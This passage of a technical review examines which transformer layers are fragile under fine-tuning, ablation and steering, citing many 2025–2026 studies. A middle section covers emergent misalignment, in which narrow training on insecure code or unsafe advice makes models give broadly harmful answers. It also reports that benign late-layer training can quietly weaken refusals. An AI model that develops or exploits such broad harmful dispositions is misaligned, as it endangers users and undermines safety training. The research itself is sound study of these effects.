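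The repair map comes from training rank-4 adapters in windows of about five layers. The training data paired corrupted GSM8K problems with clean solutions, and the score was the change in accuracy on corrupted problems.

Patching every layer at once should restore nearly all the answers. If it restored fewer than 80%, the researchers treated that model's causality map as exploratory. Of the five models, only Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, and Llama 3 8B reached 80%. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5, while in Llama 3 it worked best at layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8.

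Layers that ranked high on sensitivity tended to rank low on causality, with rank correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama 3. But neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. The correlation between causality and repair is even less certain. It was −0.64 in Llama 3 and +0.48 in Phi-3.5, where the confidence interval ran from −0.84 to 0.91.

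### Two ways a disturbance travels

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, typos and other corruptions caused a large divergence in the first layers, and later layers removed between 21% and 60% of it. Labiosa and colleagues call this pattern spike-and-suppress.

In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence started small and grew with depth, a pattern called late accumulation. About 5% or less of the initial divergence disappeared, except with sound-alike words, where 35% to 40% did. The pattern was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the shallowest third for the 1.5B model, 2.90 times for the 7B model and 4.10 times for the 14B model.

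A larger divergence did not mean more errors. On three other kinds of typo, Llama 3's last-layer divergence was about five times Phi-3.5's, but Llama 3 kept 87–90% of its correct answers while Phi-3.5 kept only 60–72%.

Massive activations may also distort the sensitivity map. They barely depend on the text, so if they dominate the average over tokens, the clean and corrupted averages will look alike through the middle layers. The divergence would then appear to rise sharply once the late layers cancel them. Leaving the first token out of the average would show how much of the late accumulation is real.

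### Cascade disruption on clean text

The researchers attribute the failure of early repairs to cascade disruption. To measure it, they gave the original and adapted models the same clean problems and computed the LRD between the two at every layer. The LRD was exactly zero before the trained window, then nonzero from the window through every later layer. In all four models they measured, the total LRD was largest for the earliest windows and shrank as the window moved deeper.

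This is direct evidence that a repair meant for typos also changes how a model processes clean text. The trend with depth is weaker evidence, because divergence is summed over all later layers and early windows have more of them. If every adapter caused a divergence of 0.01 at each later layer, a window at layers 0 to 4 of a 32-layer model would total 0.27 and one at layers 20 to 24 would total 0.07. The average divergence per later layer, or the divergence at the last layer, would be a fairer comparison.

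### Which windows cost the most accuracy

The sweep used 500 GSM8K problems and three training runs per window. The figures are changes in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, compared with the model without an adapter:

| Trained layers | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
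| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Deepest window (27–31; Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

A negative figure means the adapter failed at its own task. Collateral damage here means a loss of accuracy on clean problems, which the study reports only for adapters in all layers. With those adapters, accuracy fell by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 14.1 in Qwen2.5 and 11.4 in Llama 3. These losses are about as large as those on corrupted problems, so the adapters seem to have harmed the models' mathematical ability in general.

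Training a wider window of layers did more damage in the middle of Phi-3.5. Training three layers there caused a drop of 2.8 points, five caused a drop of 5.3, and seven caused a drop of 7.8. Width made little difference near the output.

The sweep only partly fits the cascade explanation. Total disruption was greatest for the earliest windows, but accuracy fell most for the early-middle ones. In Qwen2.5, adapters in layers 0 to 4 disrupted later layers more in total than those in layers 8 to 11, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 7.8. Across each model's six windows, more disruption tended to go with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.66, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

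The paper also says that the layers flagged by its diagnostics were the most damaging places for an adapter, but this is only roughly true for patching. In Phi-3.5, patching flagged layers 1 to 8, but the worst window was layers 10 to 14. In Qwen2.5, patching was too unreliable to flag any layers. Layers 8 to 11 were in the sweep because two measures based on weights and gradients had predicted that they would be the best place for an adapter.

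Something other than the amount of disruption must therefore matter. The earliest adapters may repair some misspelled words before later layers process them, which would offset part of the harm. Later layers may also correct some early changes, as they do after researchers remove a component. Or the early-middle layers may be more important for mathematics. Measuring accuracy on clean text for every window would help separate the first explanation from the others, because clean text has no typos for an adapter to repair.

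The same kind of sweep had almost no effect on MMLU scores. Training layers 10 to 14 lowered Phi-3.5's score by 1.8 points, and no window in Qwen2.5 changed the score by more than 0.1 points. Labiosa and colleagues tentatively attribute this to MMLU's short answers. A better test would vary answer length while keeping the skill the same.

The table leaves out two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In Gemma, training any one window changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In Mistral, training any window lowered accuracy, by up to 19.4 points, but when the researchers retrained one window with a fifth of the learning rate, the loss disappeared. A lower rate might shrink the losses in the other models too, so this result makes any claim about depth less certain.

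The broad pattern held in a second round of training with fresh adapters. The worst windows were again in the early middle, including layers 10 to 14 of Llama 3, which the first sweep had skipped. Training that window lost 12.2 points. Qwen2.5's deepest window went from a small gain to a loss of 0.3, so the deepest layers are better described as harmless than helpful.

### A gain produced by cut-off answers

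An earlier version of the experiment had suggested the opposite. It let the models write only 100 tokens, which often cut off a solution before the final answer, and the scoring program counted such solutions as empty. Any adapter that made solutions shorter therefore appeared to improve accuracy, even if the shorter solutions were worse.

Labiosa and colleagues rescored the same trained models with a limit of 512 tokens. An adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra term meant to keep activations stable, went from a 7.3-point gain to a 3.5-point loss. One in layers 24 to 27 of Qwen2.5 went from an 11.6-point gain to a 7.5-point loss. The researchers recommend comparing every intervention with a control that produces answers of the same length.

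The Qwen2.5 case also shows how much the training run matters. The old adapter in layers 24 to 27 lost 7.5 points under the corrected scoring, while newly trained adapters in the same layers gained 0.3. That difference of nearly eight points is as large as the gap between the best and worst windows in the sweep.

### Training can help most in the same layers

In other experiments, training the middle layers worked best. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided OLMo2 models into five segments in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* and put adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. The 7B model scored 37.5% on GSM8K with adapters in one middle segment, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. Training the first or last segment generally gave worse results.

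They also checked what the 13B model retained, using perplexity on two sets of instructions. On one set, the original model scored 14.53. Training the middle layers gave 14.54, the first segment 14.61, the last 14.65 and all layers 14.70. Training the middle layers raised perplexity least, but the differences are too small to show much about lost abilities.

The models' starting points probably explain much of the conflict with the typo experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained base models that had a lot to learn about solving problems on request. Labiosa and colleagues trained mostly finished assistants, and the three models they kept already solved 78% to 89% of clean problems. If a change in the early-middle layers strongly affects mathematics, it can help a weak model a great deal but mostly harm a strong one.

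Late layers may seem safe to train partly because they learn less. *DiaBlo* (2025), which proposes another way to train a small part of each weight matrix, trained one block of eight layers at a time in the base version of Llama 3 8B. GSM8K accuracy was 60.7% for layers 0 to 7, 58.9% for layers 8 to 15, 40.5% for layers 16 to 23, and 31.6% for layers 24 to 31.

An adapter's effect can drop sharply from one layer to the next. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) moved an adapter from layer 20 to layer 21 in Qwen3-8B, on a task that required tracing values through a short program. The distance over which the model could trace a value fell from 20.5 lines to 5.2. The paper explains that useful middle-layer computation must still follow the adapter. In a test of this explanation on a model that runs its layers several times in a loop, an adapter active only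 in the last pass worked at layer 6 but did almost nothing at layer 20.

Freezing the late layers can also reduce forgetting. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained either the first 23 or the last five layers of a 28-layer language model on a series of tasks. Training only the last five caused little forgetting, but the model also learned little. When only the first 23 were trained, the model learned about as well as when all its layers were trained and forgot much less. Late layers can therefore cause little forgetting when trained alone but still contribute to it when trained with the rest of the model.

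Forgetting also depends on which matrices within a layer are trained. Labiosa and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) found that two small models forgot least with attention-only adapters. One of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B, lost 16 points on GSM8K after general chat training with adapters in both attention and MLPs. Some forgetting comes from outside the layers, so a sweep over layers cannot detect it. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that freezing part of the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the final residual stream into token scores, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings.

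### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change how a model behaves without making it less capable. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained on code with security flaws also gave toxic responses to general prompts. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

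This differs from a weakened refusal, where a model complies with harmful requests it used to decline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) draws that distinction and calls the effect robust across model families and sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and mostly after the model had nearly learned the intended task. How common the effect is therefore seems to depend on the data and on when training stops.

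Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give the best evidence on layer depth. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other topics, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. In some runs they trained the whole model, and in others only three neighbouring layers.

To separate how much a model learned from how far the behaviour spread, they compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic with the rate on another topic. The two followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

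$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx c + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If both models started at 50% unsafe answers on medicine and 16% on home repairs, and training raised the medical rate to 84%, the home repair rate would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one.

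Training only the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. One of the five models, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer, so the pattern does not seem to depend on attention. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training the whole model, while changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved it by at most 0.13.

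A line with a low slope can still mean more harm if it starts higher. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore paired models trained in early layers with models trained in late layers, matching them so that their rates of unsafe answers on the training topic were nearly equal. The late-layer model gave fewer unsafe answers elsewhere in 63% of 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of only about two points. Where both models had learned the behaviour well, with at least 50% unsafe answers on the training topic, the late-layer model gave fewer elsewhere in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

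Training later layers does not confine every behaviour. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. In a separate reading comprehension test, later layers again had lower slopes, so training them can limit useful as well as harmful transfer.

The results also depend on what counts as unsafe. The main judge model rated up to 98% of answers on the training topic as unsafe, compared with at most 25% under the rubric from the original emergent-misalignment work. Early layers still had steeper slopes under both. The study excluded test results in which 25% or more of the answers were incoherent, so it provides little evidence about collapse. The rate of unsafe advice also doesn't measure whether the model lost knowledge or arithmetic ability.

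### Why steering gives a different map

Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice, one layer at a time. Steering produced unsafe answers most often at middle layers and rarely near either end. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth, although it was hard to estimate at layers where steering barely worked.

One reason may be that a steering vector adds the same values at every token, while trained weights can respond to the text. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the two as ways to transfer reasoning skills from a trained model to the version before that training. Training one selected layer, either with LoRA or in full, worked across depths, but a fixed vector worked poorly near the output. Letting the vector's strength vary by token improved results at all four late layers they tested. The study measured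 gains in the target skill, not damage, but it shows that training can work at a layer where a fixed vector works poorly.

In informal experiments on a 48-layer model, steering produced the most misalignment at layers 20 to 28, and adapters trained on a single layer were also most effective there. Adapters at layers 29 to 31 sometimes taught the narrow behaviour without the broad one, but only weakly, and single rank-1 adapters at later layers did not work. When the researchers trained adapters in all layers and then removed those in the first 12 and last 12, misalignment fell by only about 25%.

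These observations can fit with the falling slopes. A small adapter produced the most misalignment when placed in the middle layers, whereas the slope compares how much misalignment spreads with how well the model learned the training topic. Early layers can therefore have a high slope even if a rank-1 adapter there has little effect.

The damage may spread through directions the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of such directions in a model before any harmful training. Removing them from the residual stream throughout training lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it as high as 45.4%. If later layers read these directions, training the layers before that point can act through them and affect many topics at once. Training the layers after it would have to change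 each answer more directly, which might explain the lower slopes.

Blocking the internal features that lead to misalignment may work only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged a fixed set of these features during training and cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

### Lost ability or changed disposition

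A lower score can mean that a model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but no longer uses it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) shows that a score can fall much further than the ability does. A small transformer learned one set of facts and then trained on new ones. At its worst, it recalled only 12% of the old facts. For 86% of the old facts, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half of the possible answers, but an answer from the other half usually ranked above it.

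Behaviour can also change sooner than the representations behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that the time until a behaviour disappears is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the underlying representations drift away is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. A short training run may therefore stop a model from showing an ability that is still largely intact.

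For refusals, the late layers are the fragile ones. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on harmless data left the signal for refusing a harmful request in place, but a signal for complying rose earlier and higher. The strongest safety-related change was in the MLP down-projections of the final layers. A developer who trains only the deepest layers to protect mathematics might therefore weaken refusals without seeing it in a GSM8K score.

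The typo experiments might have lost accuracy because training the adapter on GSM8K solutions damaged the model's arithmetic, or because it taught the model a terser way of writing that leads to more mistakes. Briefly retraining the model on a few ordinary solutions would help distinguish the two. If most of the lost accuracy comes back immediately, the arithmetic was probably intact.

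## Whether the fragile layers are the same in every model

Most results so far come from one model or a handful. Llama 2 7B needs its layer 1, while Pythia 6.9B can lose any single layer except layer 0. Training layers 10 to 14 hurt Phi-3.5's mathematics, but training any window of layers made little difference to Gemma 2. Comparing fragile layers across models requires first deciding which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

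### Four ways to match layers

| What is the same | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Layer 11 is the worst layer in a 28-layer model and in an 80-layer one | The worst layer keeps its number in models of different length |
| Relative depth | The worst layer is at 0.4 in both, so it is layer 11 in one and layer 32 in the other | The number grows in proportion to the number of layers |
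| Functional landmark | The worst layer is the one that writes the massive activation, wherever that is | The worst layer moves with the landmark, and supplying the missing activation by hand removes most of the damage |
| Shape of the damage profile | Both profiles start high, flatten out and have one later peak, at different depths | The curves match after one of them is shifted or stretched |

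Comparing layer 0 across models doesn't show whether fragile layers match by index, relative depth or function, because layer 0 has index 0 and relative depth 0 in every model and is always the first to process the token vectors. Comparing Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B doesn't separate index from relative depth either, because all three have 32 layers.

Agreement between two models is also weak evidence. If the worst layers of $n$ models fell at independent random depths, the chance that all of them lie within a fraction $w$ of the network would be

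$$P = n\,w^{\,n-1} - (n-1)\,w^{\,n}.$$

If the most fragile layer fell at a random depth in each model, two models would agree to within a tenth of their depth 19% of the time. Five models would all agree to within a fifth of their depth only 0.7% of the time, so a claim that models share a fragile depth needs at least five models.

### Critical layers for mathematics

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) removed the layers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and tested each damaged model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 harder problems from MATH500. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60–80%. The critical layer in Qwen was 23, at a relative depth of 0.85, while Llama had two, layers 15 and 18, at 0.48 and 0.58.

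The fragile layers therefore differ between the models in both index and relative depth. The sublayer that matters also varies. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, removing either attention or the MLP did harm, while at Llama's layer 18 almost all of the loss came from the MLP. The text stayed fluent in the published examples. Without layer 23, Qwen set up a problem about reading speed correctly, but then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300.

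Layer 23 is also among the layers that Song and colleagues found Qwen3-8B needs for GSM8K, but its relative depth there is 0.66. One shared number among several fragile layers could easily be a coincidence.

Nepal and colleagues looked for a landmark that might explain the positions. They sorted the token vectors into 50 clusters after the first layer, sorted them again after each later layer, and measured how well the two groupings $C$ and $D$ agreed:

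$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,D) = \frac{2\,I(C;D)}{H(C)+H(D)}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the groupings share and $H$ is the information in each grouping. The score is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. It fell sharply on mathematical text between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, and the critical layers lie within those ranges. The score hardly fell on trivia questions, where no layer was critical.

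This is the best candidate for a location tied to mathematical ability across models, but the evidence is thin. Each range covers about a fifth of the network, so one critical layer would fall in it by chance about a fifth of the time. The analysis also used only one long prompt per task, and the researchers call it exploratory.

The result on post-training is stronger. The study tested four versions of each model: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all four versions, at every level of difficulty, even though post-training improved the models' mathematics.

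On trivia, removing any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 10–30%. Whether damage peaks sharply at a particular layer therefore depends on the ability tested as well as the model. The first layers were an exception in both families, since removing layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama left the model unable to write coherent text.

### Removing layers from models of up to 70 billion parameters

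In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared many more models, the largest being Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They also included state-space models, which replace attention with a running memory that each token updates. For every layer they measured necessity and plasticity. Necessity is the ablation drop, measured as a rise in task loss. Plasticity is how much LoRA training on the same task changes the layer's weights, measured as $\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F$.

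In the transformers, including the two largest, necessity was highest near the input, often with a spike at layer 0. Plasticity was highest near the output in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and all of these models had a negative rank correlation between necessity and plasticity, even with layer 0 excluded. In the two largest models, the correlation was close to zero because training also changed the early layers.

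This is good evidence for a common pattern in which removing the earliest layers does the most harm. But the measure is loss on a reference text, which can miss deeper layers that a model needs to generate its answers. A rank correlation over all layers can also hide a narrow peak like the one at Qwen2.5's layer 23.

The opposite trends also mean that the damage from removing a layer is a poor guide to the effects of training it. Abbes and colleagues took models of about 3 billion parameters and trained six layers of each on one task, then on a second. The transformers forgot more of the first task when the six most plastic layers were trained than when the six least plastic were. In the state-space models, the choice of layers made no significant difference.

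The same model can even have two different profiles, depending on the measure. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) removed single layers and checked whether models still distinguished two senses of the same word. Removing early-to-middle layers did the most damage in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-32B. In Llama 3.2 3B, whichever layer was removed, the distance between the two senses remained but the difference in the resulting predictions almost vanished. The researchers did not test the differences between models statistically, because the models' depths and score scales differed too much to compare directly.

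### Maps of how one layer disturbs another

A disturbance map records how much an intervention at one layer changes what each later layer does. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, made such maps for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Let $u_\ell$ be the vector that layer $\ell$ normally adds to the residual stream, and $\tilde u_\ell^{(s)}$ the vector it adds after an intervention at an earlier layer $s$. The disturbance is

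$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{\left\|u_\ell - \tilde u_\ell^{(s)}\right\|}{\left\|u_\ell\right\|}.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the later layer's addition has changed by half its normal length. The researchers used four interventions:

- skipping layer $s$ throughout;
- skipping it only while the model reads the prompt, to see whether the effect lasts into the answer;
- subtracting what layer $s$ wrote from the input of one later layer and recomputing only that layer;
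- making the same subtraction but measuring only the tokens of the answer.

In all five models, the layers that disturbed later ones most tended to be away from the network's ends. These layers formed a compact band in Qwen3-4B, a broader one in Qwen3-14B, and a broad, irregular one in Gemma. In a related analysis of what each layer contributes, Llama's layers alternated between roles instead of forming one smooth band. The researchers conclude that relative depth is a better guide than the layer index to where the influential layers are, but that it identifies only a region.

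However, an interior band is a weak form of agreement. If each model's most influential layer fell at a random depth, all five layers would lie in the middle 80% of their networks about a third of the time. The researchers suggest that the band starts earlier in Qwen3-4B because it has fewer layers, but it has 36, the same number as Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B does have narrower vectors, so width or training would better explain the difference between those two models.

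The maps also seem to conflict with the removal experiments, in which removing the earliest layers did the most harm. One reason is that $D$ measures how much the computation changes during school mathematics, and a large change does not necessarily make the model lose an ability. Another is that Zhang and colleagues skip a layer and then average each later addition over all tokens before comparing, so opposite changes at different tokens cancel out.

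### A small model with an extreme peak

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, tested all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a model with only 135 million parameters. In what he calls ablation, he replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights instead of skipping the layer. In a second test, he added random noise half as large as the normal spread of the weights to 13 of the layers. The intact model had a perplexity of 22.6.

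| Layer | Relative depth | Change in perplexity, averaged weights | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 38.6 |
| 1 | 0.03 | +2,737% | 54.7 |
| 8 | 0.28 | +2,396% | 58.4 |
| 10 | 0.34 | +9,871% | 58.7 |
| 11 | 0.38 | +63,419% | 4,323 |
| 14 | 0.48 | +5.0% | 19.4 |
| 17 | 0.59 | −0.6% | 18.5 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.0% | 1,289 |

Replacing layer 11 raised perplexity to about 14,400. Layer 12 of Llama 2 7B is at almost the same relative depth, but it was the least harmful layer to remove. If replacing a layer and removing one are at all comparable, this is clear evidence against matching layers across models by relative depth.

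Averaging MLP weights and skipping a layer may not be very comparable tests. Two MLPs can do similar work with their hidden neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights can produce a layer that adds meaningless output to the residual stream, while a skipped layer adds nothing to it. However, the noise test supports the result for layer 11, because the same amount of noise did far less damage in the neighbouring layer 10.

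The zeros for layers 0 and 29 are probably an artefact. Neither layer has two neighbours to average, so their weights presumably didn't change. Wietrzykowski classifies both as redundant, but noise damaged both, and layer 29 severely.

He also calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because adding noise there improved perplexity. All these figures come from ten sentences, so a small improvement is much less convincing than a rise to several thousand. Nobody seems to have checked whether layer 11 produces a massive activation in this model. If it does, SmolLM2 and Llama 2 7B would both be fragile at the layer that produces the massive activation, though that layer's position would differ between them.

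### Steering the same tasks in 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering works at similar layers in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The steering was meant to make a model perform 11 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or naming a country's capital, without examples in its prompt.

The researchers built two kinds of steering vector. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts that contain examples, and they add it to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is a copy of the residual stream from such a prompt, and it replaces the stream at one layer. They tried every layer and compared the results with the model's accuracy when given five examples.

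Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads, function vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in only 52% of model-task combinations. Task vectors, with the best layer, reached it in 35%. Some models did not respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely across models and tasks. Raj had already found a smaller difference of this kind among four models, where Qwen2.5 responded best at deeper layers than the other three.

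Some of the variation in the best layer is probably noise. The function-vector tests used 50 word pairs per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and neighbouring layers would often be impossible to rank. Noise cannot explain why steering fails at every layer in some models. The study measured only whether steering worked, so it gives a reason to distrust a steering layer chosen on another model, but it does not compare collateral damage across models.

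### Fragile models and fragile layers

Models can also differ in how easily they break at a given depth. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, steered seven models in a random direction at five-eighths of their depth. They set the vector's length to 0.3 times the length of the average activation, then counted how often the model still produced the correct answer to a factual prompt:

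| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Facts still produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 9.1% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 2,560 | 27.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 39.4% |

In a smaller test without steering, GPT-2 produced 15% of the facts, and Mistral and Llama 2 7B each produced 47%. Relative to these baselines, steering left GPT-2 with about 60% of its recall, Mistral with about 84% and Llama 2 7B with only 9%. GPT-2 scores low mainly because it recalls few of the facts even without steering.

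Llama 2 7B's result may be partly an effect of scaling. Grant and Wang average activations over the tokens of a text. If that average includes the first token, whose vector in Llama 2 7B has a length of about 2,970, then in a 20-token text that token contributes a vector of length about 150 to the average. At the nominal strength of 0.3, the steering vector would have a length of about 45, more than three times that of an ordinary token's vector, which has a length of about 13 if its entries are about 0.2.

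The researchers steered each model at only one depth, so the table ranks models, not layers. In another experiment, they tested three depths per model. At each depth, they set to zero the 20 coordinates that change most when a sentence is reworded, and compared the effect with that of zeroing similar coordinates. The ratio of the two effects was highest a quarter of the way through seven models and halfway through OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. With so few depths tested, the true peaks could be some distance away.

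### Mixture-of-experts models and models from 2026

Few of these tests include models released in 2026. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava, 2026) tested one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each. The researchers blocked the 40% of experts with the smallest weights in one region at a time, then counted how many of 100 translated programs matched or nearly matched the intact model's output. The count was 64 when they blocked experts in layers 0 to 9, 67 for layers 10 to 29 and 80 for layers 30 to 39.

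The middle region has twice as many layers, so if the losses add up, its damage per layer was the lowest of the three. In every case, at least 92 of the 100 outputs were still valid code, so most of the damage was a change in the program rather than a loss of the ability to write one.

Two other mixture-of-experts models were most fragile late in the network. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) blocked the most-used experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to 12% at layer 2, to 9% at layer 10 and to 3% at a deep layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested six of OLMoE's 16 layers. Removing the three experts with the most weight for each token raised the loss by 0.214 at the last layer and by at most 0.061 at the other five. Removing seven experts hardly affected the typical token at any layer, but at the last layer it raised the loss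 by more than 2.6 for the 5% of tokens affected most.

The difference between the models may be real, but the experiments also removed different kinds of experts. The Qwen3.6 experiment removed the experts with the smallest weights, and that model's late layers spread tokens almost evenly over their experts, so others can easily replace the ones removed. The experiments on the other two models removed the experts that contributed the most. Blocking both kinds of expert in one model, layer by layer, would distinguish between these explanations.

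### What could cause the differences

A fair test of a cause changes one factor and holds the others fixed. The closest comparisons are these:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Four versions each of two models (Nepal and colleagues) | The critical layers for mathematics stayed the same |
| Late stage of pretraining | OLMo before and after its final stage (Da Silva and colleagues) | No significant difference in how predictions form across layers |
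| Normalization | 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch (Sun and colleagues) | The size of the massive activations changed, but there was no damage profile |
| Attention or state-space layers | Both kinds inside one model, Zamba2 (Abbes and colleagues) | Attention layers caused less than their share of the removal damage |
| Depth and width | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which match on both (Grant and Wang) | Very different resistance to random steering |

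Only the first comparison holds the rest of the model's history fixed and measures damage at every layer. Da Silva and colleagues also compared their models' layer counts, attention heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and other design features, and found no pattern that explained where steering failed. They note that the models also differ in training data and optimization, and say they lacked the resources for controlled experiments.

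The Zamba2 comparison is informative because both kinds of layer were trained in the same run. Attention blocks make up 16.7% of the model's layers. They accounted for 10.4% of the harm from removal but 36.3% of the change during LoRA training. These blocks share weights, so each weight receives a training signal from several depths, which may explain part of the 36.3%.

Depth and width alone cannot explain the differences in fragility, because Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and the same vector width. Several attention heads share keys and values in Llama 3 and Mistral, but not in Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 13B also lacks this sharing, yet it is nearly as robust as Llama 3 8B in this test. Size might explain the gap between the two Llama 2 models, but the larger one is both deeper and wider, and the scaling problem could affect the two models differently.

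There is not even a rough comparison of this kind for training data or mixture-of-experts design. None of these studies tests the effect of chance either, by comparing two models that differ only in their random starting weights. If two such models had different critical layers, much of the search for causes in architecture and data would be unnecessary.

### A rule for the first layers and a map for the rest

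The evidence for a general rule is strongest for removing layers near the input. The cornerstone layers of Llama 3 and Mixtral are near the input, and so are the layers whose removal leaves Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 unable to write. The pattern holds in transformers from several companies, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in some hybrid models. In a Falcon hybrid tested in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing the first state-space layer lowered accuracy the most.

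The first layers are among the most fragile to remove, but the most fragile layer is sometimes a later one. In the Qwen hybrid from the same study, the attention sublayer of layer 15 mattered most and the first layer came second. In SmolLM2, removing layer 11 did about 23 times as much damage as removing layer 1.

The similarity between models in the first two or three layers also has limited practical use, because few people edit or steer those layers. For the remaining layers, the evidence suggests that each model needs to be mapped separately. The critical layers for mathematics, the golden layers for factual edits, the best steering depths and the way typos spread all differ between model families. Features such as massive activations may eventually explain some of this variation, but so far they have been matched to only a few fragile layers in a few models.

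Post-training did not change which layers are critical for mathematics, so a removal map of a base model is a reasonable first guess for its fine-tuned versions. A newly pretrained model needs its own map, even if it comes from the same family and has the same number of layers.

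## How to find fragile layers before making a change

The surest way to find a model's fragile layers is to try the planned change at every layer and measure what it breaks. Researchers have proposed scores that take less compute and need little or no steering, but most predict where a change will have its intended effect rather than where it will do harm.

### A direct test

For steering, the test has seven steps:

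1. Choose tests that have nothing to do with the target behaviour: a multiple-choice knowledge test, a task with written-out solutions such as GSM8K, a sample of ordinary human text, and a few dozen prompts that call for long answers. Keep half of each for the last step.
2. Build the steering vector at every layer, from the same examples and by the same method.
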